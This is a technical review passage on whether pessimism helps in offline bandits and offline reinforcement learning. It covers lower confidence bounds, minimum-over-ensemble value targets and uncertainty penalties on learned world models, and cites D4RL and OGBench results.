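The two rules choose differently when every known arm is worse than the prior mean. Suppose one arm averaged 0.40 over 100 logged trials and a second arm has no trials. The first arm's posterior mean is 0.42, while the second's is still the prior mean of 0.50, so the Bayesian rule picks the second. If the prior is correct, this choice is better about 77% of the time and gains 0.08 on average.

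An LCB that uses only the log will keep the known arm however bad it is, because an untried arm has an infinitely wide margin. Xiao and colleagues describe this failure for logs whose well-sampled arms are all bad. An LCB applied to the posterior is less extreme and picks the untested arm until the penalty weight exceeds about 1.45. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the Bayesian view for longer tasks, treating unseen actions as uncertain rather than bad in themselves.

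But someone may have had a good reason to avoid the untested arm. Aouali and colleagues assume that the logged actions are independent of the arms' true values. A shopkeeper who never stocks a product may know that it would not sell, and that knowledge does not appear in the sales log. The prior mean for such a product should then be lower than for products in general. An LCB would rightly penalize this product, but it would also penalize one the shopkeeper had never heard of.

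### Raw averages and neural ensembles

The formula gives the raw sample mean as τ goes to infinity, which amounts to a prior that treats an arm worth a thousand as just as plausible as one worth a half. Nobody believes this about click rates, but the greedy rule in most bandit theory uses raw means, so its failures there are not evidence against posterior means. They do show that a penalty can usefully substitute for missing shrinkage.

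The mean of a neural ensemble is not necessarily a posterior mean. If five models each fitted arm B's four trials exactly, all five would score it at 0.65. They would then share any error caused by luck in those trials, and neither averaging nor a penalty on spread could remove it. For an option unlike anything in the training data, a correct posterior mean falls back towards the prior mean, whereas an ensemble averages several extrapolations that may all be too high.

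*Priors Matter* (2025), which concerns Bayesian methods for deep reinforcement learning, argues that exploration methods that rely on an approximate posterior need it to be close to the true one. Choosing an option, however, doesn't require a full posterior. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that acting on a calibrated predictor is optimal among all rules that use only the predictor's output. For a system that scores options, calibration means that across all the cases with the same set of scores, the true values average out to those scores.

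Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. For example, a model that gives every option the overall average is calibrated but can't help you choose between them. If the scores are not calibrated, averaging loses its guarantee, and a penalty restores it only if the amount subtracted matches the overestimate. It is often more natural to correct the scores directly, by shrinking them or recalibrating them on held-out data.

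### When the prior is wrong

In the two-arm example, A is still preferred if the prior is moderately wrong. The preference switches to B if τ is above about 0.34, or if τ stays at 0.1 and the prior mean is above about 0.59. This is because an analyst who thinks arms vary a lot will put more weight on B's four trials, and one who thinks arms are generally good will expect B to be good despite having little data on it.

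Either belief can be mistaken, and the mistake matters more when the chooser picks the highest score. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so under selection. They work on Meta's large-scale online experiments and address this problem by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

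When the prior is wrong, a penalty can help or hurt, depending on the kind of error. If the prior is too wide or its mean is too high, the posterior mean overrates poorly tested arms, and a penalty can offset some of the error. If the prior is too narrow, shrinkage already lowers the estimates of promising new arms too much, and a penalty will often make this worse. Someone who doesn't know which error they are making has no general reason to prefer the penalty.

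Aouali's thesis also tests the method in simulations with deliberately corrupted prior means and covariances. Performance fell as the errors grew, and errors in the means hurt more than errors in the covariances. The method still beat a simpler Bayesian one that learned about each action separately, especially with many actions. This is encouraging for people with only a rough prior, but the test did not include a pessimistic rule, so we can't tell from it whether a penalty would have helped.

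Even a good prior offers no guarantee for one particular problem. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that if the true value is fixed, any prior that spreads its probability over several values is misspecified. If three options were all worth zero, an analyst who halved their estimates and chose the highest would still be disappointed by 0.42 on average, instead of 0.85 without halving. A good prior prevents disappointment only on average across many problems like those it describes, so it suits a company that runs thousands of similar experiments much better than someone who faces a single unusual decision.

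### Caring about the worst case

The theorem also assumes that the chooser wants the highest expected reward. Another chooser may want the arm with the highest floor, meaning the level that the arm's true mean will exceed with, say, 95% probability. For a normal posterior, this floor is the posterior mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. That is an LCB whose penalty weight follows from the chooser's aim, so it needs no tuning.

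Avoiding large regret is a different aim, and a penalty can work against it. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) studies the level that regret stays below with high probability, given the log. In its example, one arm has a known reward of 0, and the others have higher posterior means but just enough uncertainty for their LCBs to be 0 as well. If the LCB rule breaks the tie in favour of the known arm, it gives up the higher means and any chance of a reward above 0. For ten arms and 90% confidence, the paper's bounds imply that the greedy rule has lower regret than the LCB rule once the penalty weight exceeds about 2.3.

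Petrik and colleagues ran simulations with normal posteriors in which the greedy rule also beat a published LCB algorithm, and they found no penalty weight that reversed this. Their own method, which can choose at random between arms to hedge against regret, generally did better than both. They agree that an LCB is the right choice for someone who wants a floor on reward.

Choosing the option with the higher floor can sacrifice expected reward for a much smaller gain in the floor. In the example with one bad arm and one untested arm, the 95% floor is about 0.35 for the bad arm and 0.34 for the untested one. Choosing by floor therefore means keeping the bad arm, which raises the floor by 0.01 but lowers expected reward by 0.08.

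Even this depends on using the chosen arm many times, so that the noise in individual rewards averages out. For a single use, that noise is much larger than the uncertainty about either arm's mean. The reward then has a 95% chance of exceeding about −0.41 with the known arm and about −0.34 with the untested one, so a cautious chooser should pick the untested arm too.

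## Does taking the lowest value estimate help in offline reinforcement learning?

Taking the lowest of several value estimates can turn a useless policy into an excellent one when nothing else keeps the policy close to the data. The mean of two estimates often works as well or better if the policy is already kept close in some other way. Estimation errors matter more in offline reinforcement learning than in a bandit, because in a task with many steps an error in one estimate spreads to the others.

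### How a value function learns from its own predictions

A value function Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, often 0.99. Offline training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a recorded transition from the dataset: a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.
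2. Let the current policy choose an action a′ in s′.
3. Move Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′).
4. Adjust the policy so that it chooses actions with a higher Q.

The third step is called bootstrapping because the target contains one of the network's own predictions. The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but the policy supplies a′, and the dataset may contain no similar action in any similar state. The network then has to extrapolate. Some of its estimates will be too high, and the fourth step steers the policy towards those overestimated actions. An online learner would try the action, get a disappointing reward and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action to correct the error.

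A one-point error in the network's estimates can grow about a hundredfold. Suppose every action gives a reward of 0 and leads back to the same state, so every true value is 0. The dataset contains only one action, and the network values another, unrecorded action one point above it. The policy picks the unrecorded action, so the target for the recorded one is 0.99 × (its own value + 1). If the unrecorded action stays one point ahead throughout, the recorded action's value rises from 0 to 0.99, then 1.97, and eventually approaches 99.

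Suppose we now train several networks and use their lowest prediction for each action. They agree on the recorded action, but their predictions for the unrecorded one have a standard deviation of 1. With two networks, taking the minimum lowers the unrecorded action's score by 0.56 on average, which leaves it 0.44 ahead, and the recorded action's value still climbs to about 43. With five networks, the reduction is 1.16, which puts the recorded action ahead and keeps its value at 0. A reduction large enough to change the policy's choice can remove all of the error, but a slightly smaller one removes only part of it.

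### Ten networks, or five hundred

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested this idea by changing only the number of value estimates in SAC, an algorithm that normally takes the lower of two. Their version, SAC-N, trains N value networks on the same target, which uses the lowest of the N predictions. The policy also maximises the lowest prediction.

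The penalty grows slowly with the number of networks. The formula An and colleagues use puts the minimum about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean for ten networks, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.0 for five hundred. Going from ten to five hundred networks therefore only about doubles the penalty weight.

They also checked that taking the minimum penalized the right actions. In a run with ten networks, it lowered the scores of random actions much more than those of recorded actions throughout training. This gap widened as they added networks. Random actions are an easy test, since most are nothing like the recorded ones, but the method could not work without such a gap.

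The main experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, many from simulated robots. The robots here are halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, and "full-replay" data contain everything an expert recorded during training. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert trained online. The numbers in brackets are ensemble sizes.

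| Dataset | SAC (2) | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 29.7 | 28.0 (10) | 28.4 (10) |
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.2 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| halfcheetah-full-replay | 86.8 | 84.5 (10) | 84.6 (10) |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| hopper-full-replay | 41.1 | 102.9 (200) | 105.4 (50) |
| walker2d-medium | −0.3 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| walker2d-expert | 0.7 | 107.4 (100) | 115.1 (10) |
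| Average of all 18 datasets | 16.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

These gains are among the largest that any form of pessimism has produced. Plain imitation of the recorded actions averaged 49.9, and CQL, the leading method at the time, averaged 73.7. CQL lowers the value of actions outside the dataset without measuring how uncertain each one is. On hopper-medium, extra networks raised SAC from the level of a random policy to that of an expert.

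Larger ensembles did not always help. On halfcheetah-random and halfcheetah-full-replay, two networks did slightly better than ten. On the replay datasets in general, SAC-N needed five networks or fewer to reach its reported performance. Larger ensembles did not help CQL either. Its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with two networks to 43.7 with a hundred, perhaps because CQL was already pessimistic enough.

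### What happened to averaging

None of this compares the minimum with the average of the same networks. The closest comparison involves a slightly older method, REM, which Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) introduced in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. REM trains an ensemble on randomly weighted averages of its members' predictions. They designed it for tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as Atari games.

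An and colleagues adapted it to robots, which can choose from a continuous range of actions. They tried ensembles of 2 to 1,000 networks and reported the best result on each dataset. Its average score was 6.2, far below SAC-N's 84.5 and also below imitation's. On hopper-medium and walker2d-medium, it scored below 1.

This is strong evidence that averaging alone can't control bootstrapping errors. Averaging leaves shared errors in place, and the policy will favor the actions whose values they inflate. But the result comes from a continuous version of a method designed for discrete actions. That version also had no constraint keeping the policy near the recorded actions, so we can infer little from the result about averaging in systems that have one.

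### The networks have to disagree in the right places

Hopper needed hundreds of networks because the networks were too similar. They agreed at the recorded actions, as training intended, but they also tended to slope the same way around them. An and colleagues show why this weakens the penalty. If the networks agree at a recorded action and their predictions are roughly linear nearby, then at a distance k in some direction the variance of their predictions is about

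k² × (variance of their slopes in that direction)

If all the value estimates have nearly the same slope in one direction, taking their minimum barely penalises unrecorded actions in that direction, so the policy can choose actions whose values are overestimated.

The second algorithm, EDAC, adds a diversity term to the training loss that makes the networks' slopes differ more. The next table shows its effect on hopper. Every run takes the minimum over 50 networks, and the two columns differ only in the weight on the diversity term.

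| Hopper dataset | Weight 0 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| random | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| medium | 7.3 | 101.6 |
| expert | 2.3 | 110.1 |
| medium-expert | 46.9 | 110.7 |
| medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 |
| full-replay | 105.6 | 105.4 |

Fifty networks were nearly useless on the medium and expert data until the diversity term made their estimates differ. They did well without the term on the replay data, and adding it made results considerably worse on data from a random policy.

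The penalty for disagreement has to be small for recorded actions as well as large for unrecorded ones, so it isn't enough to increase disagreement everywhere. On walker2d-expert, An and colleagues tried directly increasing the variance of the predictions at recorded actions. Weak versions made the estimates explode, and strong versions made them far too low. In the strongest version, the standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy earned a raw return of 368. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236.

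Very small datasets are harder. In one D4RL task, a simulated hand must learn to reposition a pen from 25 human demonstrations totaling 5,000 transitions. SAC-N scored 9.5, compared with 25.8 for imitation and 52.1 for EDAC.

### How a shared pessimistic target can become optimistic

SAC-N gives all its networks the same target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that this common design is flawed because lowering some estimates can raise others.

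Suppose a network extrapolates in a straight line from two recorded actions, at positions 0 and 1. Its prediction for an unrecorded action at position 2 is

2 × Q(1) − Q(0)

A pessimistic target lowers Q(1) by 1 and Q(0) by 3, because the networks disagree a lot at position 0. The prediction at position 2 then changes by −2 + 3 = +1, so the two penalties have made an unrecorded action look better. A further penalty on the final estimate may or may not be large enough to cancel this increase.

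Their algorithm, MSG, addresses this by training each network separately. Network i learns from its own prediction, with the target r + γQᵢ(s′, a′). MSG applies pessimism only when it updates the policy, using a lower confidence bound (LCB) computed from the trained networks' estimates.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the difference for very wide neural networks. Let C be the matrix that describes how predictions at the policy's next actions depend on the values of the recorded ones, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carry errors through repeated updates. Let dᵢ be the error that network i has because of its random starting weights. After many updates, the amounts subtracted from the mean are

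- independent targets: √(average of (B dᵢ)²)
- shared targets: B × √(average of dᵢ²)

With independent targets, each network's error passes through all the updates before the spread is measured, so the result is a standard deviation and can't be negative. With shared targets, the spread is measured first and the updates then act on it. Since C can have negative entries, like the −1 on Q(0) in the straight-line example, the result can be negative, and subtracting it then gives a bonus.

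To see whether this happens outside the proof, they simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear models. After they excluded cases where learning might diverge, at least one action received an optimistic bonus in 221. The problems were artificial and a single bonus was enough to count, so this result shows that the flaw is easy to produce, but not how much harm it does.

### Mazes that shared targets could not solve

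Taking the lowest estimate did clear harm in D4RL's antmaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze. The dataset contains only runs along arbitrary paths, and the reward is 1 near the goal and 0 everywhere else. To succeed, the learner has to join pieces of different runs, and the value of reaching the goal has to propagate back through hundreds of predictions.

On the two datasets for the largest maze, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 networks, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. The best earlier published results that Ghasemipour and colleagues list were 39.6 and 47.5, from a method called IQL. Versions with shared targets failed to solve the medium and large mazes with either four or 64 networks, whether they used the minimum or an LCB, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. Ensembles that need less computation because their members share many of their weights were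 also unreliable.

On the robot-running tasks, by contrast, increasing MSG's ensemble from four networks to 64 made no noticeable difference. A single network did better than four networks with a shared LCB. The single network had no ensemble penalty, but it did have a CQL-style term that lowered the values of the policy's own actions. Taking the shared minimum over 64 networks instead of four gave much worse results on 7 of 12 datasets.

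That last result is hard to reconcile with SAC-N, which uses a shared minimum and did very well on the same robots. Part of the explanation may be that 64 networks are too few for hopper. An and colleagues scored only 7.3 on hopper-medium with 50 undiversified networks but 100.3 with 500. Still, SAC-N's scores show that a shared target does not always fail.

MSG's results are also weaker evidence for pessimism than they appear. On both sets of tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried only penalty weights of 4 and 8 for ensembles with more than one network, and tried a weight of zero only with a single network. The experiments therefore compare forms of pessimism and ensemble sizes, but not a penalised ensemble with its own mean. Most of MSG's best maze results also used some of the CQL-style term, which Ghasemipour and colleagues found could be necessary when the data were narrow, as with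 recordings of an expert only, or when small deviations could be very harmful, as with hopper and walker2d.

### When the mean of two networks is enough

Later methods rely much less on the minimum. *Flow Q-Learning* (FQL; Park, Li and Levine, 2025) trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, then trains a policy to reach high values while staying close to that model. FQL has two value networks. The policy always maximises their mean, so the only choice is whether the training target uses the mean or the minimum.

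Park and colleagues use the mean by default. They use the minimum for D4RL's adroit tasks, which involve a robotic hand, and for the large and giant ant mazes in OGBench, a newer and generally harder benchmark. They say the minimum was "slightly better" there. In total, they use the mean for 51 of their 73 tasks and the minimum for the other 22.

They also compared the minimum and the mean directly on a selection of tasks, with eight runs per setting. The mean often performed better. The comparison is fair because they tuned the strength of the imitation term separately for each version. If they had tuned it only for the minimum, the mean might have seemed too optimistic only because it needed a stronger imitation term.

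Park and colleagues point to similar findings from online reinforcement learning in RLPD (2023), *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) and *SimBa* (2025).

On the original antmaze tasks, MSG had needed 64 networks and a heavy penalty. FQL uses the mean of two networks and scored 84 and 83 on the two datasets for the largest maze. FQL also used larger networks, a more flexible policy, an imitation term and a later version of the datasets, so the comparison is not controlled. But FQL's scores show that these mazes can be solved without a pessimistic target.

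Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build on FQL. Their method, FAC, uses the imitation model a second time, to estimate how common each action is in the data. It lowers the value of rare actions and leaves common ones alone. The two methods choose between minimum and mean as follows:

| Tasks | FQL | FAC |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | minimum, in the runs by Chae and colleagues | minimum |
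| D4RL antmaze | mean | minimum |
| D4RL adroit | minimum | minimum |
| OGBench ant mazes | minimum | minimum |
| Other OGBench tasks | mean | mean |

Chae and colleagues chose FAC's rules to match the usual settings of earlier methods, so those choices can't show which rule is better. On D4RL antmaze, FAC with the minimum averaged 90.5 and FQL with the mean averaged 83.5, but FAC's extra penalty could account for the whole difference.

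On the running robots, both methods used the minimum of two networks' estimates, and FQL averaged 71.8 against FAC's 88.2. Chae and colleagues attribute FQL's weakness to overestimation. If they are right, taking the minimum was too mild to prevent it, as in the example where it left the recorded action's value at 43. In an OGBench puzzle task where both methods used the mean, FAC succeeded every time and FQL 30% of the time. A pessimistic value function clearly helped there, but FAC's penalty depended on how rare an action was, not on how much the networks disagreed.

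Chae and colleagues also ran a test similar to best-of-n sampling. At each step, they drew up to 50 candidate actions from the trained policy and took the one with the highest estimated value. FQL performed much worse as the number of candidates grew, while FAC performed about the same. FQL's value function evidently still contained large overestimates, which did less damage when the policy drew only one action at a time.

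### Breadth of data, sparse rewards and long tasks

The breadth of the data explains part of the pattern. Replay data contain good and bad actions from many stages of learning, so the networks are trained on examples of what goes wrong, and taking the minimum over a few networks is enough. Medium and expert data cover a much narrower range of behaviour, and on hopper the minimum was useless with these data without hundreds of networks or a diversity term. The adroit tasks also fit this explanation, since Park and colleagues preferred the minimum for these tasks and some of the datasets are tiny.

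The ant mazes in OGBench do not fit this pattern. Their data come from runs towards random goals, which should cover the maze well, yet taking the minimum worked slightly better. In their experiments with MSG, Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that large ensembles helped in the mazes, where the data were broader, but not on the running robots. But the mazes also had sparser rewards and required more joining of separate runs, so the broader data may not be the reason.

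Sparse rewards and long tasks give a reason to expect the opposite result. In the OGBench mazes, the reward is −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, being one step closer raises the value by 0.99^H when the goal is H steps away, which is 0.61 at 50 steps but only 0.05 at 300. Far from the goal, a tiny difference in how widely the value estimates for two actions are spread could therefore outweigh real progress. Taking the minimum also lowers each target slightly, and bootstrapping accumulates these reductions over the task.

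The mean has this problem too, because ordinary errors in its estimates can also exceed 0.05. The results also don't fit the argument, since neither the sparsity of rewards nor the length of the task predicts which rule will do better. Park and colleagues chose the minimum for the giant ant maze, one of the longest tasks in the benchmark, but chose the mean for mazes with a humanoid robot, where the rewards are just as sparse. Chae and colleagues describe the running robots, whose rewards are dense, as susceptible to overestimation.

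A better predictor of whether taking the lowest estimate helps is whether anything else restrains the policy. REM had no other restraint and collapsed, while FQL trains its policy partly to imitate the data and usually does well with the mean.

### When the agent can try its choices again

There is even less reason to take the minimum once an offline policy starts to collect new data, because the agent can test an overestimated action and correct the estimate. The ENOTO method trains an ensemble offline with a pessimistic term, then drops that term when training continues online.

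Park and colleagues continue training FQL online with the same objective, adding the new data to the old. With the mean, the success rate rose from 40% to 92% in a task where a robot arm moves two cubes and from 28% to 86% in one where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball, but only from 12% to 22% in a humanoid maze. FQL also improved online with the minimum. On an Adroit task that involves moving a ball, its score rose from 0 to 62, while none of the five other methods tested got above 7.

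## Does penalising an uncertain world model help?

An offline learner can't try actions in the real environment, but it can try them in a learned model of it. Penalising the steps where the model is uncertain has raised scores in many experiments, but part of the gain seems to come from masking errors in the value function. Adding a penalty to a method that averages over a hundred models barely raised its average score.

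### Practising in a learned model

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and the next state. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced the standard penalised method, which has four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the dataset. Each predicts the next state and reward as a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act for a few steps, with a randomly chosen network supplying each outcome. This imagined trajectory is called a rollout.
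3. Replace each imagined reward r with r − λu, where u measures the models' uncertainty about that step.
4. Train the policy and its value function on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps, then return to step 2.

*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single iteration of MBPO, an online method that alternates between learning a model and learning a policy. MBPO has no penalty, so it is the natural baseline.

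The theory behind MOPO resembles that of the lower confidence bound. Suppose u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough to convert that error into the most future reward it could cost. A policy's penalised return in the model is then a lower bound on its real return. Yu and colleagues prove that the trained policy's real return is at least

max over π of [real return of π − 2λU(π)]

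where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along the path that π takes in the model. One good policy that stays where the model is accurate is therefore enough.

The practical algorithm departs from this theory in two ways. With a discount factor of 0.99, the simplest version of the theory sets λ at 99 times the largest possible reward, but Yu and colleagues tune λ instead because the practical u is only a rough guide to error. The proof also assumes full-length rollouts, while MOPO's lasted at most five steps.

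On 12 D4RL datasets of running robots, MOPO averaged 36.7 to MBPO's 23.5 and did better on 11 of the 12. Yu and colleagues also removed the penalty from MOPO itself, and the table gives the raw returns. "Mixed" data come from a policy's whole training history up to a medium level. In the last two tasks, the robot has to do something different from the behaviour in the data, such as jumping when the data contain only running.

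| Task | MOPO | Penalty on disagreement | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-mixed | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
| walker2d-mixed | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 |
| halfcheetah-jump | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
| ant-angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference on the first task but a large difference on the last two, where the policy had to go beyond the data. The −981 score is unstable, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across six runs, and MBPO scored 2,971 on the same task without any penalty. On ant-angle, however, MBPO also failed.

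Yu and colleagues also penalised the model's true error, which a real user could not measure. This version scored 6,984 on halfcheetah-mixed and 3,819 on the jumping task, so replacing MOPO's rough measure of model error with a perfect one would have helped little.

### What each penalty measures

Researchers have measured the models' uncertainty in several ways:

| Method | Measure of uncertainty |
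|---|---|
| MOPO | Largest standard deviation that any one model predicts |
| MOReL | Largest distance between two models' mean predictions |
| LOMPO | Variance across models in the log-probability of one sampled next state |
| M2AC | Difference between one model's predicted distribution and that of the others combined (a KL divergence) |
| Ensemble variance | Average of the predicted variances, plus the variance of the mean predictions |
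| MOBILE | Disagreement between the value targets that the models imply |

MOPO measures uncertainty by the noise a model predicts in the outcome, not by disagreement between models. MOReL ends the rollout with a large negative reward when its uncertainty measure passes a threshold. The basic method is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to penalise epistemic uncertainty in imagined transitions, for use on real robots.

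### Do the penalties track model error?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared all of these measures except MOBILE's with the models' true error. In their first test, they trained models on one dataset and evaluated them on other datasets from the same robot.

The second test was closer to what happens in training. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed those policies' imagined steps in the real simulator to get the true error at each step. The table shows the rank correlation between penalty and error, where 1 means the steps rank in the same order on both.

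| Measure | halfcheetah, other datasets | halfcheetah, exploited model | hopper, other datasets | hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| LOMPO | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| M2AC | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Three of the measures tracked error fairly well, although on halfcheetah they became less reliable once a policy had exploited the model's errors. The last two, from LOMPO and M2AC, were nearly useless on halfcheetah. Lu and colleagues note that both were designed for other settings, LOMPO's for models that work from images and M2AC's for online learning with much less data.

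Errors came in spikes during a rollout rather than building up steadily, and the model often recovered afterwards. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a step from the worst 10% than for one from the rest about 90% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying steps far from the data, at 79%. Detecting large errors better than distance from the data is useful in a penalty, because it leaves the policy free to visit unfamiliar states where the model is accurate.

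### Longer rollouts with larger penalties

If errors spike only occasionally and the penalty catches most of the spikes, rollouts can be longer. Lu and colleagues tried 20-step rollouts, using the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty and a rule that adjusted λ automatically. With the same settings on all 12 datasets, this scored 49.0 on average, while their own run of MOPO, tuned for each dataset, scored 34.2.

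Searching for the best combination of penalty, λ, rollout length and number of models on each dataset then raised the average to 65.2. The selected penalty was an ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine of the 12 datasets. On hopper-medium, the score rose from 17.3 to 69.3 with a λ of 37 and rollouts of 42 steps.

These gains are large, and the penalty tracks real errors. But the rollouts also became longer, and the main comparison doesn't include equally long rollouts without a penalty. The longer rollouts may therefore have helped independently of the penalty.

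### Failure with a perfect model

If model error is the problem that penalties solve, a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. All the usual penalties are then zero, because there is no model uncertainty.

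The next table compares MOBILE, one of the best penalised methods at the time, with RAVL, the paper's own method. RAVL takes the minimum over several value networks and does not penalise the model's uncertainty.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
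| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| hopper-mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

When MOBILE was given a perfect model, its performance collapsed on five of the nine datasets and fell sharply on a sixth. The same would happen to any method whose only safeguard is a penalty on model uncertainty, because a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise, and without the penalty these methods all reduce to the same procedure.

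The problem arises at the states where rollouts stop. Suppose the recorded states cover positions 0 to 10 on a line, the agent can move one position per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. The agent can reach position 15 only on the last step of a rollout that starts at 10. The training target for position 14 includes the value of position 15, but no rollout continues from 15, so training never corrects that value. If the network overestimates it by 100, then after discounting, the error adds 99 to the value of position 14 and about 95 to the value of position 10, and the policy learns to head for 15.

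Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states. They confirmed the mechanism in a simple two-dimensional environment with perfect dynamics, where ten-step rollouts made the value estimates grow without limit and the reward had no effect on the policy. Correcting the values at only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states used in training, fixed the problem completely.

Inflated rewards from the learned model did not explain the exploding values on D4RL. The rewards would have had to be around 100 million to do so, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

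This suggests that earlier penalties often worked by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalising uncertainty also keeps the policy away from those states. Sims and colleagues found that the model penalties were correlated with disagreement between value networks, the quantity RAVL penalises.

The experiment is evidence that, at least on these benchmarks, the penalty belonged on the value estimates rather than on the model. It doesn't count against pessimism in general, because RAVL is itself pessimistic. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models of the D4RL robots are already very accurate. They suggest combining the two kinds of penalty where the model is poor, since its errors could do real harm there.

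### Averaging over a hundred models

Longer rollouts are another way to handle edge-of-reach states, and they make it possible to drop the penalty on the model. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) built on this idea in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy to get the highest average return over 100 models, which stand in for a posterior distribution over possible environments. If the posterior is correct, the policy that maximises this average has the highest expected return, for the same reason as in a bandit.

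NEUBAY runs each rollout in a single model from start to finish instead of merging the models' predictions. The policy has a memory of the states, actions and rewards so far, so during training it can learn to infer which model it is in and act accordingly. It does the same in the real environment without further training, which is called test-time adaptation.

Keeping the models separate matters when the policy can learn from its first few actions. Suppose a known arm pays out 50% of the time, while half the models predict that an untested arm pays out 90% of the time and the other half predict 10%. The merged prediction is also 50%, which gives no reason to try the untested arm. A policy that tries it, finds out which models were right and then keeps the better arm gets a payout on about 70% of pulls on average over a long run.

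Ni and colleagues ran a bandit test of this kind. The log contained only arm 0, which gave a reward with probability 0.5, and the policy had 100 pulls per trial. The models agreed closely about arm 0 and disagreed roughly ten times as much about arm 1. With a large enough penalty, the policy always chose arm 0. Without a penalty, it tried arm 1 briefly and then kept whichever arm was better. The unpenalised policy did slightly worse than the penalised one when arm 1 was bad, and much better when arm 1 was good.

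In a made-up example, the policy spends ten pulls on arm 1 and then always identifies the better arm. It earns 47 instead of 50 if arm 1 pays out with probability 0.2, and 80 instead of 50 if that probability is 0.8.

In the earlier two-arm example, the chooser had to commit to one arm, but here a policy that tries an arm and finds it worse than expected wastes only a few pulls. The advantage disappears if the first mistake is fatal or if the policy cannot observe the results of its actions. It also depends on the models making reasonable predictions about arm 1, and with no data on that arm, those predictions come from how the networks were initialised and trained.

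### Why the rollouts have to be long

Let ε be the error in the value estimate at the end of a rollout of H steps, and let δⱼ be the training error at each step before it. Ni and colleagues extend an argument by Sims and colleagues to show that the error at the start of the rollout is at most

sum of γʲδⱼ over the H steps + γᴴε

With γ = 0.99, a 5-step rollout passes on 95% of the final error, a 64-step rollout 53%, a 256-step rollout 8%, and a 512-step rollout 0.6%.

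The drawback is that errors in the model's predictions have more time to accumulate. NEUBAY limits them partly through layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and here stops the predicted states from growing out of control. Without it, the worst errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

NEUBAY still uses uncertainty, but only to end rollouts. It stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL also stops at a threshold but adds a large negative reward there, whereas NEUBAY leaves the reward unchanged and uses its value network to estimate the remaining return.

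The resulting rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps. A stricter cutoff did much worse. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of the disagreement in the dataset, most lasted only about one to ten steps. The average score on the D4RL running robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the score was 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets in the test. The value estimates had become far too high, as Sims and colleagues would predict.

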